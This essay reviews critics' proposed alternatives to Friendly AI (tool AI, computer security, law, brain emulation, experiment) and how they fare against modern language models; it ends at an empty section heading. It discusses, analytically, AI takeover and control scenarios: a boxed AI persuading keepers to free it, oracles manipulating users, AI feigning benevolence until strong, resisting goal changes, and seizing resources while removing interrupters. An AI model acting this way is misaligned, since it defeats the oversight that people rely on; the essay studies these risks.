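# Alternatives to Friendly AI: how the critics' proposals of 2008–2014 held up in the age of language models

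## What Friendly AI was, and how to judge the alternatives

Friendly AI is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an artificial intelligence that can improve itself and whose builders have shown in advance, ideally by proof, that its goals are good for people. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out an early version of the idea. The Singularity Institute, a small American charity that grew up around his work, made Friendly AI its main answer to the risk that advanced AI might wipe out humanity. The charity renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

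Between 2008 and 2014, a scattered group of critics, including an economist, a charity evaluator and several computer scientists, read the institute's case and proposed alternatives. Some thought the danger was real but the remedy was wrong, while others thought the whole framing was confused. AI has since arrived in a form that almost nobody on either side had described, so we can now see whose ideas held up.

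### The argument, step by step

The clearest short version comes from an opponent. Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors, and people kept asking him to evaluate the institute. In 2012 Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, boiled its case down to six steps, which he offered as his own impressions:

1. There is some chance that within 20 to 100 years someone will build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way.
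2. The AGI will probably have a utility function and will act to maximise it.
3. Its intelligence will give it the power to reshape the world to suit that function, and people will not be able to stop it.
4. So the function had better be in reasonable harmony with what people want. If it is, the AGI is "Friendly". If not, the AGI would more or less wipe out humanity.
5. Without great care the function will be of the bad kind, because the things people value are a tiny subset of the things that are possible.
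6. So somebody must work out a theory of Friendliness in time for the first strong AGI.

Step 2 does more work than it seems to. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. A system that maximises such a function works out the expected utility of each action *a* open to it,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is the number that the function assigns to the outcome. The system then takes the action with the highest total. An agent, in the sense that matters here, is a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal.

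An AI that maximises U gives no weight to anything U leaves out. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, used the example of a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. (Luke Muehlhauser was the institute's executive director.) Without any malice, such a machine would prefer a plan that yields 1,000,001 paperclips and ruins a town to one that yields 1,000,000 and leaves the town standing. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, attributed the danger to indifference, because a powerful AI may have other uses for the energy and raw materials that people need to stay alive.

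On a weak reading, step 2 is almost trivially true. Karnofsky pointed out that one can fit a utility function to any program's behaviour after the fact. The institute needed the strong reading, on which a single utility function drives what the system does.

Step 3 depends on self-improvement. An AI that can do AI research can rewrite its own program or design a successor, and the improved version is better at making the next improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and colleagues noted that each gain makes further gains easier to find, but that the easiest gains are found first. They conceded that the resulting speed was hard to estimate but still expected it to be high, mainly because they thought software was the bottleneck. By the time anyone found the right program, there might be enough surplus hardware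 to run many fast copies of it, and the AI could go from human-level research ability to superintelligence before anyone had safety measures ready.

For steps 4 and 5, Muehlhauser and Helm asked the reader to imagine a genie of unlimited power that will return in fifty years, demand a set of moral principles, and enforce them to the letter for ever. If told to maximise pleasure, the genie would fill the universe with the smallest minds that can feel pleasure, each running the same blissful moment on a loop. If told to minimise human suffering, it would painlessly kill everyone. Philosophers have found such counterexamples to every moral theory so far, and these are much more serious when a machine is about to apply the theory everywhere than they are in academic discussion.

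Engineers fix most things after the first version breaks, but Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that this function has to be right before the machine runs, because an AI that can foresee the effect of a change to its own goals will usually reject the change. They gave the example of offering Gandhi a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. He will refuse it, because he does not now want people killed. This is good if the AI's goals are good. If they are slightly wrong, the AI has the same reason to keep them, and by step 3 nobody can make it change them.

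Yudkowsky and colleagues at the institute hoped to guarantee what an AI was trying to do, though they did not think anyone could guarantee what its actions would lead to. Nobody can tell by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. They wanted this kind of guarantee to hold even after the AI had changed its own code perhaps a million times.

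This rested on a rule about risk that Yudkowsky had learned from his own mistakes. In the 1990s he had meant to build an AGI as fast as possible. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he described looking back in late 2002 at what his earlier designs would have done and concluding that only refusing to proceed until he knew it was safe could have saved him. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a 2012 series on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a blunter reason for working everything out beforehand, which is that nobody can try several intelligence explosions and keep the best one.

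The argument is valid enough if one grants its steps, but there are many of them, and any could be wrong. Karnofsky thought it far more specific than it looked, because it depended on a sudden jump to AGI that the institute had not publicly argued for. He judged the chance to be over 90% that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or close to nonsensical, but he gave no calculation for that figure.

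### Five ways to break the chain

The alternatives are easiest to tell apart by the step each disputes. Besides Karnofsky, the main figures include Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar whose position Wei Dai's *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* quotes at length, and Robin Hanson, an economist who argued for law in *Prefer Law to Values*. Hanson also debated self-improving AI with Yudkowsky online in late 2008, and their exchange fills most of a book they wrote together. Copying brains had supporters at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had published a technical roadmap in 2008. In the comments on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, one of their colleagues recommended pushing for this approach.

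| Alternative | Who proposed what | Step in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Karnofsky wanted software that works out the best action and displays it, leaving people to act. | 2: an AGI will maximise a utility function |
| Computer security | Szabo wanted computers so secure that no program could break in, whatever its intelligence or goals. | 3: people will be unable to stop it |
| Law | Hanson wanted people and robots to share good law and put up with one another's differing values. | 4: its values must fit ours |
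| Brain emulation first | Researchers in Oxford wanted to copy actual human brains into computers ahead of AI designed from scratch. | 5: human values will be missing unless someone specifies them |
| Experiment | Karnofsky wanted people to learn safety by testing systems, in place of one bet on an untested theory. | 6: the theory must come first |

This sorting is a little too neat. Karnofsky appears twice because he thought tools would make experiments safe. The institute itself listed "stable brain emulations" among the research programmes it hoped to start, so the disagreement on that point was about priorities. The critics also disagreed with each other. A contributor to another LessWrong thread, *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, reviewed their positions and noted that Szabo considered work on uploading minds a waste of time.

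All five proposals took shape before deep learning, the training of large neural networks, dominated AI. The turning point is usually dated to the autumn of 2012, some months after Karnofsky's post, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. None of the five assumed an AI that would learn most of its abilities from human-written text.

### What came instead

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation that turns numbers into other numbers. The result depends on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A big model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Engineers cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words), feed in a passage, and get a probability for every token that might come next.

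At the start the weights are random, and so are the predictions. Training adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The training program computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if p was one half and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. The program then uses calculus to find which direction of change in each weight would have lowered the penalty, moves every weight a tiny step in that direction, and goes on to the next passage. After trillions of tokens the network predicts text very well. To do so it has to capture a good deal of what the text is about, since it is hard to predict the next line of a proof or a quarrel without some grasp of mathematics or people.

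Such a network only continues documents, so it may well follow a question with five more questions. To turn it into a chat assistant, developers train it further, first on examples of requests with good replies and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score (the "reward"), and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from people who compare answers, from a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as running code to see whether it works.

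The last addition is software tools. Developers wrap the model in an ordinary program that scans its output for commands in an agreed format, such as to search the web or run code. The program carries out each command, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again to continue the text. When this loop repeats for an hour, the system is an agent in the sense given earlier, though its weights may be exactly those of the chat assistant. Because the weights are only a file, anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's limits.

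Language models fit the six steps awkwardly, because nobody writes a utility function into them. Training maximises or minimises a number, but the training program computes that number, and the finished network runs without it. Finding out whether training still leaves something in the weights that acts like a goal takes experiments, because the code doesn't show it. Muehlhauser and Helm explained in a footnote that they meant a future design with a utility function over states of the world. They excluded "today's reinforcement learning agents", which they said might hijack their own reward signal and might never become superintelligent.

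Language models also seem different from the genie that Muehlhauser and Helm described, which had two dangerous properties, enormous power and complete literalness. They compared it to the golem of folklore that, when told to polish a dish, polishes it as thin as paper. A model trained on human writing has read many descriptions of dishes and usually interprets such a request as the speaker meant it. The institute's worry still partly applies, because a system can represent what people value without being disposed to act on it, and step 5 concerns what the system acts on.

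Some of the participants came close to seeing this. Yudkowsky and colleagues had suggested that an AI might learn human values by observing people and asking them questions, so the institute never thought that programmers would have to type in a list. Muehlhauser doubted the method, however, and said in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (April 2012) that "naive neural net approaches" would not do the job. By late 2013 he thought that the quickest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which would look nothing like a system designed for safety from the beginning. He said this in a conversation with Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and two young researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Karnofsky had guessed that friendliness might end up "baked in", because programmers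 tend to call software intelligent when it does what they find helpful. That is a fairly good description of how developers later turned text predictors into assistants.

### Three tests

Hindsight allows three separate questions about each proposal.

The first is the *forecast* test of whether AI developed as the proposal assumed. Every strategy relies on assumptions about the future, and some are specific enough to be proved wrong.

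Another criterion is *adoption*, meaning whether anyone carried the proposal out. If a company did what Szabo recommended without ever having heard of him, his proposal still counts as adopted. Praise for a proposal doesn't count as adoption if nobody acted on it.

*Protection* is the test that matters most: where people did carry the proposal out, did it give the safety that its proponents promised?

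A proposal can pass one of these tests and fail another. When OpenAI released its chat assistant ChatGPT in November 2022, it wrote answers and left its users to act on them, which is roughly how Karnofsky had expected intelligent software to work. At that date, tool AI passed on forecast and, whether or not anyone at OpenAI had his post in mind, on adoption. But part of the safety he promised was transparency. A tool would show which options it had considered, how each one scored and what would probably follow, so that people could check its working. Tool AI failed on this part of protection, because ChatGPT showed a fluent answer and neither its users nor its engineers could tell from the weights why it had given that answer.

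The protection test has two limits. First, proposals that nobody adopted have no record to examine, and neither does Friendly AI, which MIRI never built, so it would be unfair to judge the critics' ideas by their results while assuming that MIRI's would have worked. Second, Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was strong enough to stop. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky added that he trusted a statistical guarantee under the conditions in which it had been tested but was suspicious of extending it further. If either point is right, failure on today's systems still counts against a safeguard, but success shows only that it works on systems of about that strength.

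## The case for AI that advises and does not act

Karnofsky's model for safe AI was Google Maps. When a driver asks for a route, the program scores several on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and get another, or ignore the advice. The program plans routes far better than most people do, but Karnofsky saw no reason for it to deceive anyone, because it isn't designed to maximize some overriding quantity that deception would increase. He thought an AGI could work the same way, and that it would be safer than any AGI that acted on its own plans, even one whose designers had the best Friendliness theory they could reasonably hope for.

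### Calculate, then display

Karnofsky distinguished an agent from a tool by their instructions. Both use a data set to calculate which action would maximise some parameter, such as the speed of a journey. The agent then takes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user.

A tool calculates how to maximise P, but it has no instruction to make P large in the world. Karnofsky therefore called it a category error to say that such a program wants something. He accepted that a tool could misread a question and rank the wrong answer first, but he didn't expect it to mislead people on purpose.

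All this depends on whether programmers can separate scoring possible actions from carrying them out. Karnofsky thought they could in practically all modern software, including Google Search, Apple's Siri and the chess program Rybka. IBM's Watson answered questions by itself on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but it could also list its best candidate answers with scores and let a person choose. He also suspected, though he wasn't highly confident, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before doing any of them. If so, a programmer who wants a tool only has to leave out the instructions that carry out the chosen action.

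He concluded that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", and that anyone who expected an agent should explain why. Some designs, such as a black-box copy of a human mind, might rule out a tool, but they would have no place for a Friendly utility function either. To defend its programme, the institute needed a kind of AI whose goals engineers could write by hand but whose "execute" instruction they could not replace with "display". This is a good argument against the institute but a weaker one for tools, since AI might arrive in a form whose goals nobody writes and whose scores nobody can read.

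A tool might even make the institute's existing work unnecessary. Researchers could ask it what would follow from a proposed utility function, and study the answer, before putting that function into an agent.

Supporters of the institute had given Karnofsky three reasons to expect an agent anyway. The most common was that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this process must produce an agent. He replied that self-improving algorithms had not led to many explosions so far. He added that programmers could run a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement, or stop at a chosen level of intelligence, and get a better tool. He also expected that software able to improve itself in the relevant way would already be intelligent enough to serve as a very powerful tool.

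Others worried that a tool may need to gather data to score its options well, and that gathering data is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its data as given. If more data would help, the program can display what it would collect and why, and people can decide. He allowed that they might later let it skip some of these reviews, one domain at a time, once experience had shown that the steps worked. That is sensible, but a tool could turn into an agent through such small, well-tested steps.

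The remaining objection was that people racing for power would build agents because agents are faster. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore Friendliness theory, because applying it would slow them down. He thought the right response was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This answers the institute's objection, but it concedes a lot, because if ambitious people will build agents anyway, tool AI protects the rest of us only while somebody can stop them.

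### The program on paper

Karnofsky had worked out much of this a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, published a call and about six weeks of emails. In one email Karnofsky wrote out his imagined AGI as a few lines of code. The program does the following:

1. It reads the user's request and constructs a utility function U, which scores outcomes by how well they fit the request.
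2. For each action a in a fixed list, it predicts the outcome f(a, D) from a fixed data set D.
3. It scores that outcome, and keeps the action if the score beats the best so far.
4. At the end of the list, it reports the leading action.

In symbols, the program finds

a* = the action a that maximises U(f(a, D)),

and then shows a* to the user. This is almost the rule that a utility-maximising agent follows, except that the agent averages over several possible outcomes where f predicts only one. If someone changes the last line from "report a*" to "execute a*", the tool is an agent. Karnofsky found this reassuring, because it showed how easily programmers could leave the dangerous line out. Tallinn thought it alarming that they could so easily put it in.

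Karnofsky thought that working out what the user wants would take only human-level understanding. He expected the report to look something like Google Maps, with the plan broken into pieces and predictions for different times and assumptions. Only the prediction function, f, would have to do something that people and computers could not do in 2011. He guessed that scientists would develop it by discovering how human brains make predictions and running the same method on better hardware. When he asked Tallinn which function worried him, Tallinn said it was the prediction function.

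Tallinn worried about what a very capable predictor might do while working on a hard question. In the phone call he had imagined a machine turning the planet into computing hardware to produce or test an answer. He later asked what Karnofsky's system would do with a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and what mechanism would guarantee that the computation had no harmful side effects. Since they had defined the system as a full AGI, he said, the prediction formula, f, had become "a rug" with every potential problem swept under it. Karnofsky saw only a calculation in which the formula would take in an action and some data and return a prediction, much as people think through the consequences of an act without performing it.

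Karnofsky is right about the program as written, because a function that does arithmetic on fixed data cannot seize anything. But f was the one part of the program that did not exist, and nobody knew how to write it, so he was assuming it would be harmless.

Tallinn also pointed out that anyone could connect the tool to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the best next action and carried out the answer. In his example, the program would query the tool for which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a program would probably be easy to write. Tallinn added that groups with competing systems would want to cut the time their machines spent waiting for people.

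Karnofsky replied by predicting that people would not connect software to something that acts until they were very confident that it was safe. Connecting Google Maps to a car, he said, was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Tallinn thought this relied too heavily on several things all going right. The first AGI would have to be a tool and have no side effects, and nobody could use it to build another kind of AGI. He gave this combination less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1% after weighing further evidence.

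They agreed about misuse. Karnofsky said his tool would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about the machine doing so. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people check the user's actions, but his proposal offered no protection from an owner who meant harm.

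### Oracles and boxes

Many readers took tool AI for a new name for Oracle AI, a term that LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits to Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defined an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Karnofsky's tool could look the same from the outside, but people imagined the two working differently inside. An Oracle AI is usually imagined as having goals of its own, so its keepers have to control it despite those goals.

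An oracle's goals matter even if they sound harmless. If its goal is to answer as many questions correctly as it can, it has a reason to manipulate its users into asking easy questions. It also has a reason to make the world simpler, because a simple world is easier to predict. Bostrom discussed such problems in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the independent writer Gwern Branwen summarised them in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016).

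The usual precaution is boxing, or confining the AI physically and electronically. Its keepers might run it on a computer with no network connection, give it no machinery to control, limit it to short written answers, and wipe its memory after each question. The weak point is that someone has to read the answers for the AI to be useful, and the AI may be able to persuade that person. Yudkowsky tested this in a role-playing game, the AI-Box Experiment, in which he played the boxed AI over text chat and some of his opponents agreed to let him out.

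For this reason, work on oracles covers more than physical confinement. LessWrong's entry also lists social engineering (talking people into giving access), the choice of safe questions, and "utility indifference", or designing an AI's goals so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing some event, such as its own shutdown. Armstrong and colleagues considered several methods of control and found considerable difficulties even with an AI that only answers questions.

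Karnofsky thought most of the work on confining an AI was irrelevant to a tool AI, which, like Google Maps, would have no motive to escape. He also distinguished his tool from an oracle designed to "wish" to be helpful, since specifying that wish would probably be as hard as specifying Friendliness. If he was wrong and a tool AI did have motives, however, it would be an unconfined Oracle AI.

### Yudkowsky's reply

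In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky called the proposal a "planning Oracle" and thought it sounded safe mainly because Karnofsky had described it in English. Yudkowsky said the design had four "magical" components, meaning that nobody had explained how they worked. The machine must understand what its user wants, model the world well enough to predict the effects of actions, find a good plan without examining every plan, and explain the result.

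The search for a plan is harder than Karnofsky's code suggests. The code tries every possible action, which no computer can do for a serious problem. A plan with twenty steps and ten choices at each step has 10²⁰ versions, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years. Real planners take shortcuts, so their answers depend on which plans the method tends to generate as well as on the utility function. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube. Researchers took about thirty years to find a position that needs at least 20 moves and then a program that can solve any position in 20 or fewer. They had to invent new algorithms, because ordinary human planning can't produce such solutions. A tool that outdid them would have to invent algorithms too, which is much more than running a human prediction method on a faster machine.

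His objection to the last component is that people cannot check some correct answers. This seems to me the best point in the reply.

Deep Blue's explanation for recommending a pawn move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planning Oracle displays a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to verify even how the protein will fold, leaving them to follow the advice on faith or do without it.

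The obvious remedy, requiring plans that people can understand, makes the machine choose its words for their effect on a reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine replies that he will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. Scoring the machine only on results does not help, since a false statement might lead the user to a high-scoring result. Scoring it on the user's happiness would favour persuading people to take drugs.

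Karnofsky's program, as he wrote it, cannot fail by choosing a report for what it will make the user do. Its utility function scores the actions open to the user, and the report comes afterwards. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* defended tools in the same way, by separating the choice of an answer from the choice of how to present it, but admitted that each such detail made it less credible that almost all powerful AIs would be tools of this kind. And when a plan is too complicated to display in full, something still has to decide what to leave out.

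Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally advises. A computer reallocates memory without its owner's approval, and a car adjusts its fuel mix without displaying a suggestion first. Factory robots and high-frequency trading programs also act on their own. People notice the programs that request their input, so they overestimate how common such programs are. In most cases, getting human advice takes too much effort or adds too little. He said AI programmers were generally more interested in self-driving cars than in "just" doing Google Maps, which makes Karnofsky's example of connecting the map to the car seem unfortunate.

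In his reply, Yudkowsky firmly concluded that building a planning Oracle safely would take the same specialists as building a Friendly AI. He allowed that such an Oracle might be the best design, and said he had not got far in working out exactly what people gain by having a human approve each plan. He did not show that tools are as dangerous as agents.

### The pressure to let tools act

Even a perfectly safe tool is no help if everyone prefers an agent. Gwern's essay gives two reasons why they would.

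The economic reason to remove people from a process is that they are slow. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times faster. If a human overseer causes half the delay in trading, for example, a faster program can at most double the overall speed. The pressure to remove the person grows as the software improves. Suppose a program takes an hour to prepare a decision and a person takes ten minutes to check it. Removing the person saves one-seventh of the time. Once the program needs only a second, removing the person makes the process about 600 times faster.

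The person checking the AI's advice may also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, human players once added a lot by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, Gwern wrote, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Customers also mostly want results. A driver wants to reach the destination, and good directions are a substitute for getting there. Gwern accepted that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the move to agents, but he expected the pressure to adopt them to remain.

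Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A program that can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem or which experiment to run will usually learn more than one that cannot. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then played against itself, which took it from professional strength to superhuman. Gwern also offered a short proof that agents are never worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only communicate, so it can do whatever a tool can if it has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

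I find this less decisive than the economic reason, because "action" covers too much.

A network that chooses which part of a picture to examine acts in Gwern's sense, but it could still be a tool in Karnofsky's. AlphaGo needed to make moves during training, but the finished program could display its best move and let a person place the stone. Gwern's argument is stronger where learning requires acting in the real world, as it does for a robot arm that has to try many grips before one works.

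Gwern even doubted that Google Maps was a tool, calling it a possible "secret agent". Drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic it then measures. He also assumed that Google constantly runs experiments on users to increase their use of it, so that the whole system, including the company, does maximise something.

Bostrom had made a point related to Tallinn's worry about the prediction function, in passages of *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes. A sufficiently powerful search for solutions may have to plan its own work, including what data to gather and how to use its computers. Such a plan could begin with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who might interrupt. In that case Bostrom thought it better to build an agent on purpose, because programmers could more easily see which criteria determined its behaviour. *Tools want to become agents*, a LessWrong post, reaches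 a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone loses control of the search. A tool that looks for the best use of its owner's resources is itself one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

More recently, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, restates both of Gwern's themes, arguing that training AIs to be effective tends to make them behave more like agents and that companies want agents because their users do.

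### Drexler's services

The most developed later version of the tool position is *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed that advanced AI would arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating a document or designing a circuit. One of the jobs would be developing new services. The collection could then cover any task people wanted, and AI could speed up AI research, without a single self-improving machine that had plans of its own.

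Drexler's proposal drops Karnofsky's strict rule. A service may act as long as its task, resources and time are limited, so safety no longer depends on a person carrying out every step. The proposal also partly answers an objection in *Superintelligence*, that nobody could write special-purpose software for every job in a modern economy. The services would write much of that software themselves. Gwern lists the report among his further reading and summarises it as predicting that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agents. But Drexler did not dismiss the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he said that the importance of such concerns was "assumed, not debated".

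The dispute leaves two questions that nobody could settle by argument alone. One is whether people will leave out the execute step when adding it would be easy and profitable. The other is whether a system without that step is safe, given that people must still read its answers and decide what to do about them.

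## The case for computer security and law

Karnofsky wanted security as a safeguard in case somebody reckless launched an agent, but Nick Szabo thought it was most of the work needed. Wei Dai's 2012 thread, *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, opens with a comment Szabo had made on his own blog. Szabo wrote that talk of AGI and its "goals" was anthropomorphic, infeasible, irrelevant or hopelessly vague, and that only questions about computer security were worth asking. In his view, if computers could resist malware (hostile software such as viruses) as well as good ciphers resist codebreakers, it wouldn't matter how clever a program was or what it was trying to do.

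Writing on LessWrong as nickLW, Szabo argued that specialised programs are generally far better than general ones, so any AGI would be much worse at every particular task than the software already in use by then. He expected machines to take over most human work gradually, one program at a time, rather than through a single superintelligence. On his blog he imagined people living off their shares in the machines, as heirs live off a trust fund. Horses had fared badly when engines replaced them, he argued, because they owned nothing, but people would own the machines and would be fine as long as ownership still meant control. Malware already took that control away from some owners, which is why Szabo cared so much about securing property rights. On this view an AI's goals don't matter, because people can secure their property without knowing what an attacker wants.

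### Keys and bugs

In symmetric-key cryptography, the sender and the receiver share a secret key, a string of random ones and zeros (bits), and use it both to scramble a message and to unscramble it. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. For n = 128 that is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Suppose an attacker has a billion computers, each of which tries a trillion keys a second. Together they try 10²¹ keys a second, and going through the whole list would take

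3.4 × 10³⁸ ÷ 10²¹ = 3.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds,

or about 11 billion years. One more bit costs the defender almost nothing and doubles the attacker's work.

Intelligence doesn't help with this search. In a good cipher, a key guess that is wrong in one bit out of 128 produces gibberish, just as a guess that is wrong in sixty does, so the attacker can't tell which guesses are close and has to go through the keys. A quantum computer could search in roughly the square root of the number of steps, but the defender can cancel that advantage by doubling the key length.

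An attacker can still hope for a shortcut that avoids the search. Szabo's claim was therefore conditional on the existence of one-way functions, which are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist. One commenter objected that a powerful enough computer or a new algorithm could reverse them. The arithmetic above shows that computing power alone would not be enough. A new algorithm is a real possibility, though decades of attempts by very able people have failed to break the best ciphers.

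A longer key makes encryption harder to break, but ordinary software is safe only if its programmers left no mistake that an attacker can use. If a large program contains 100 such mistakes and its programmers have a 95% chance of catching each one, the chance that they catch them all is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An attacker needs only one that they missed, and a cleverer attacker is more likely to find it. Encrypting everything doesn't solve this, because a computer must decrypt a file before anyone can use it, and an attacker who controls the computer can read it then.

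Szabo was describing a goal, which he said some researchers he knew believed they could reach. He linked to a 2004 technical report on "virus safe computing" for Windows XP. Such work aims to stop giving every program all the powers of the person who runs it. On an ordinary computer of that time, a card game could read its owner's letters and delete the tax records. If each program gets only the files and connections it needs, a virus in the card game can damage little beyond the game itself. This is a better plan than hunting for every bug, since most bugs no longer give an attacker control of the whole machine. But software enforces these limits, and that software must itself be correct.

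Szabo also suggested that people who studied AI goals look at postconditions, which he thought were the nearest thing to a goal in software engineering. A postcondition is a statement that must be true when a program finishes. For a program that sorts a list, the postcondition is that the output is in order and has exactly the same items as the input. Szabo imagined computers always checking postconditions, and other programs ignoring the output of any program that had violated one. This would work for sorting, however strange the sorting program was. For a new drug or an investment plan, somebody would first have to define a good result in terms a computer can check, which brings back much of the difficulty he was trying to avoid.

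### Dai's change of mind

Dai had once held Szabo's view. Both men had studied computer science at the University of Washington and worked out similar ideas for digital money. A major reason for Dai's interest in cryptography was Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which features a hostile superintelligence called the Blight. Dai wanted better defences against anything like it, and shortly after reading the book he started writing Crypto++, a free library of cryptographic code. It was still among the most popular such libraries in 2012, but by then he had given up on the strategy behind it.

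One reason was economic, since Dai thought that attackers had the advantage in every field of security except cryptography. Eight years after the report Szabo had linked to, malware could easily infect the latest operating systems. Even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, which exist to provide security, had contained flaws that left the computers running them open to attack. Making protection against malware as strong as a good cipher seemed to him "quite hopeless". He had noted elsewhere that governments and large companies already had every incentive to protect their networks and spent billions doing it, yet attackers, some of them amateurs, kept getting in.

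When Dai pressed him on how much hope there was, Szabo replied that giving a probability would be false precision, but that security was at least a clearly stated goal, so people could start gathering evidence for and against it. This is a fair defence of a research programme but a weak answer to Dai, who had just described the evidence so far.

Dai's other reason would hold even if all software were perfect. He imagined living in an impregnable fortress and hearing an argument from an unfriendly AI that was wrong but so convincing that he gave up his own goals for the AI's. He asked whether he would still have his property rights. He also imagined the AI manipulating one of his robot servants until the robot served the AI while believing that it still served him. Neither case involves a break-in, so explaining what went wrong means referring to what Dai and the robot were trying to do before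 the AI interfered. He concluded that fully solving security is not very different from solving Friendliness.

This is the deeper objection, but much depends on the word "fully". Fraud already works this way. When a con man persuades a customer to transfer his savings, the customer uses the bank's software exactly as its designers intended, yet banks are still right to want software that nobody can break into. Szabo's aim was narrower. He wanted no program to be able to take over a machine without permission, a goal that can be stated without a theory of goals. Achieving it would block one way for a hostile AI to gain power, but the AI could still try to persuade people.

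Dai also answered the charge of vagueness by comparing AI goals to cryptographic security. Cryptographers have several competing formal definitions of "secure", and some schemes that satisfy a definition still leak information in ways their designers did not anticipate, for example through the time a computer takes to decrypt a message. Hundreds of researchers had worked on the problem for decades. Dai asked why AI goals, which people had barely begun to study, should count as hopelessly vague if cryptographic security in 1980 did not.

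Friendly AI would need security too. One commenter pointed out that it would stay friendly only until a human figured out how to abuse it. Similarly, anyone who steals a model's weights today can retrain the model. Dai expected a Friendly AI to fix its own low-level bugs, but he admitted that the remaining weaknesses would be hard to distinguish from failures of Friendliness. Another commenter suggested a cheap project that either camp could have taken up: filling the box around an experimental AI with fake network connections and similar traps, each wired to an alarm, so that its operators would notice an escape attempt.

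### Law and its back doors

In his reply to Dai, Szabo revised his claim to say that computer security was one of the two most important things to study, along with law. Dai had called Friendly AI an offensive approach to security, since it meant taking over the world instead of defending against anyone who tried to. Szabo thought law already filled that role. Millions of able people had developed it over more than a thousand years, and it dealt every day with real agents who had different values. He didn't believe that any philosophy invented from scratch could come close to matching it.

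A lawyer in the thread strongly suspected that this was false. Law sets out when a society should use force, but individuals such as police officers apply that force, and some of them care little for the finer points of the law. Legislators are also "backdoors" in the law. The United States Congress can pass a statute that overrides almost any rule developed by judges, even one based on centuries of experience.

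Another commenter agreed that contracts and property rights help to produce wealth, but noted that the financial industry often outmanoeuvres its regulators and that the weak are easier to restrain than the strong. The commenter thought an army would be a better comparison for powerful AI. Developed countries have fewer coups than they used to, but the commenter attributed this more to ideology and technology than to law. The commenter allowed that if laws proved easy to enforce on AGIs, the situation would be fairly manageable, even for AGIs with alien aims.

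The question was how anyone would enforce the law on something stronger than the police. The thread digressed into estimates of how many highly intelligent lawyers have ever lived, and Szabo left without answering, complaining of careless readers.

### A country to retire to

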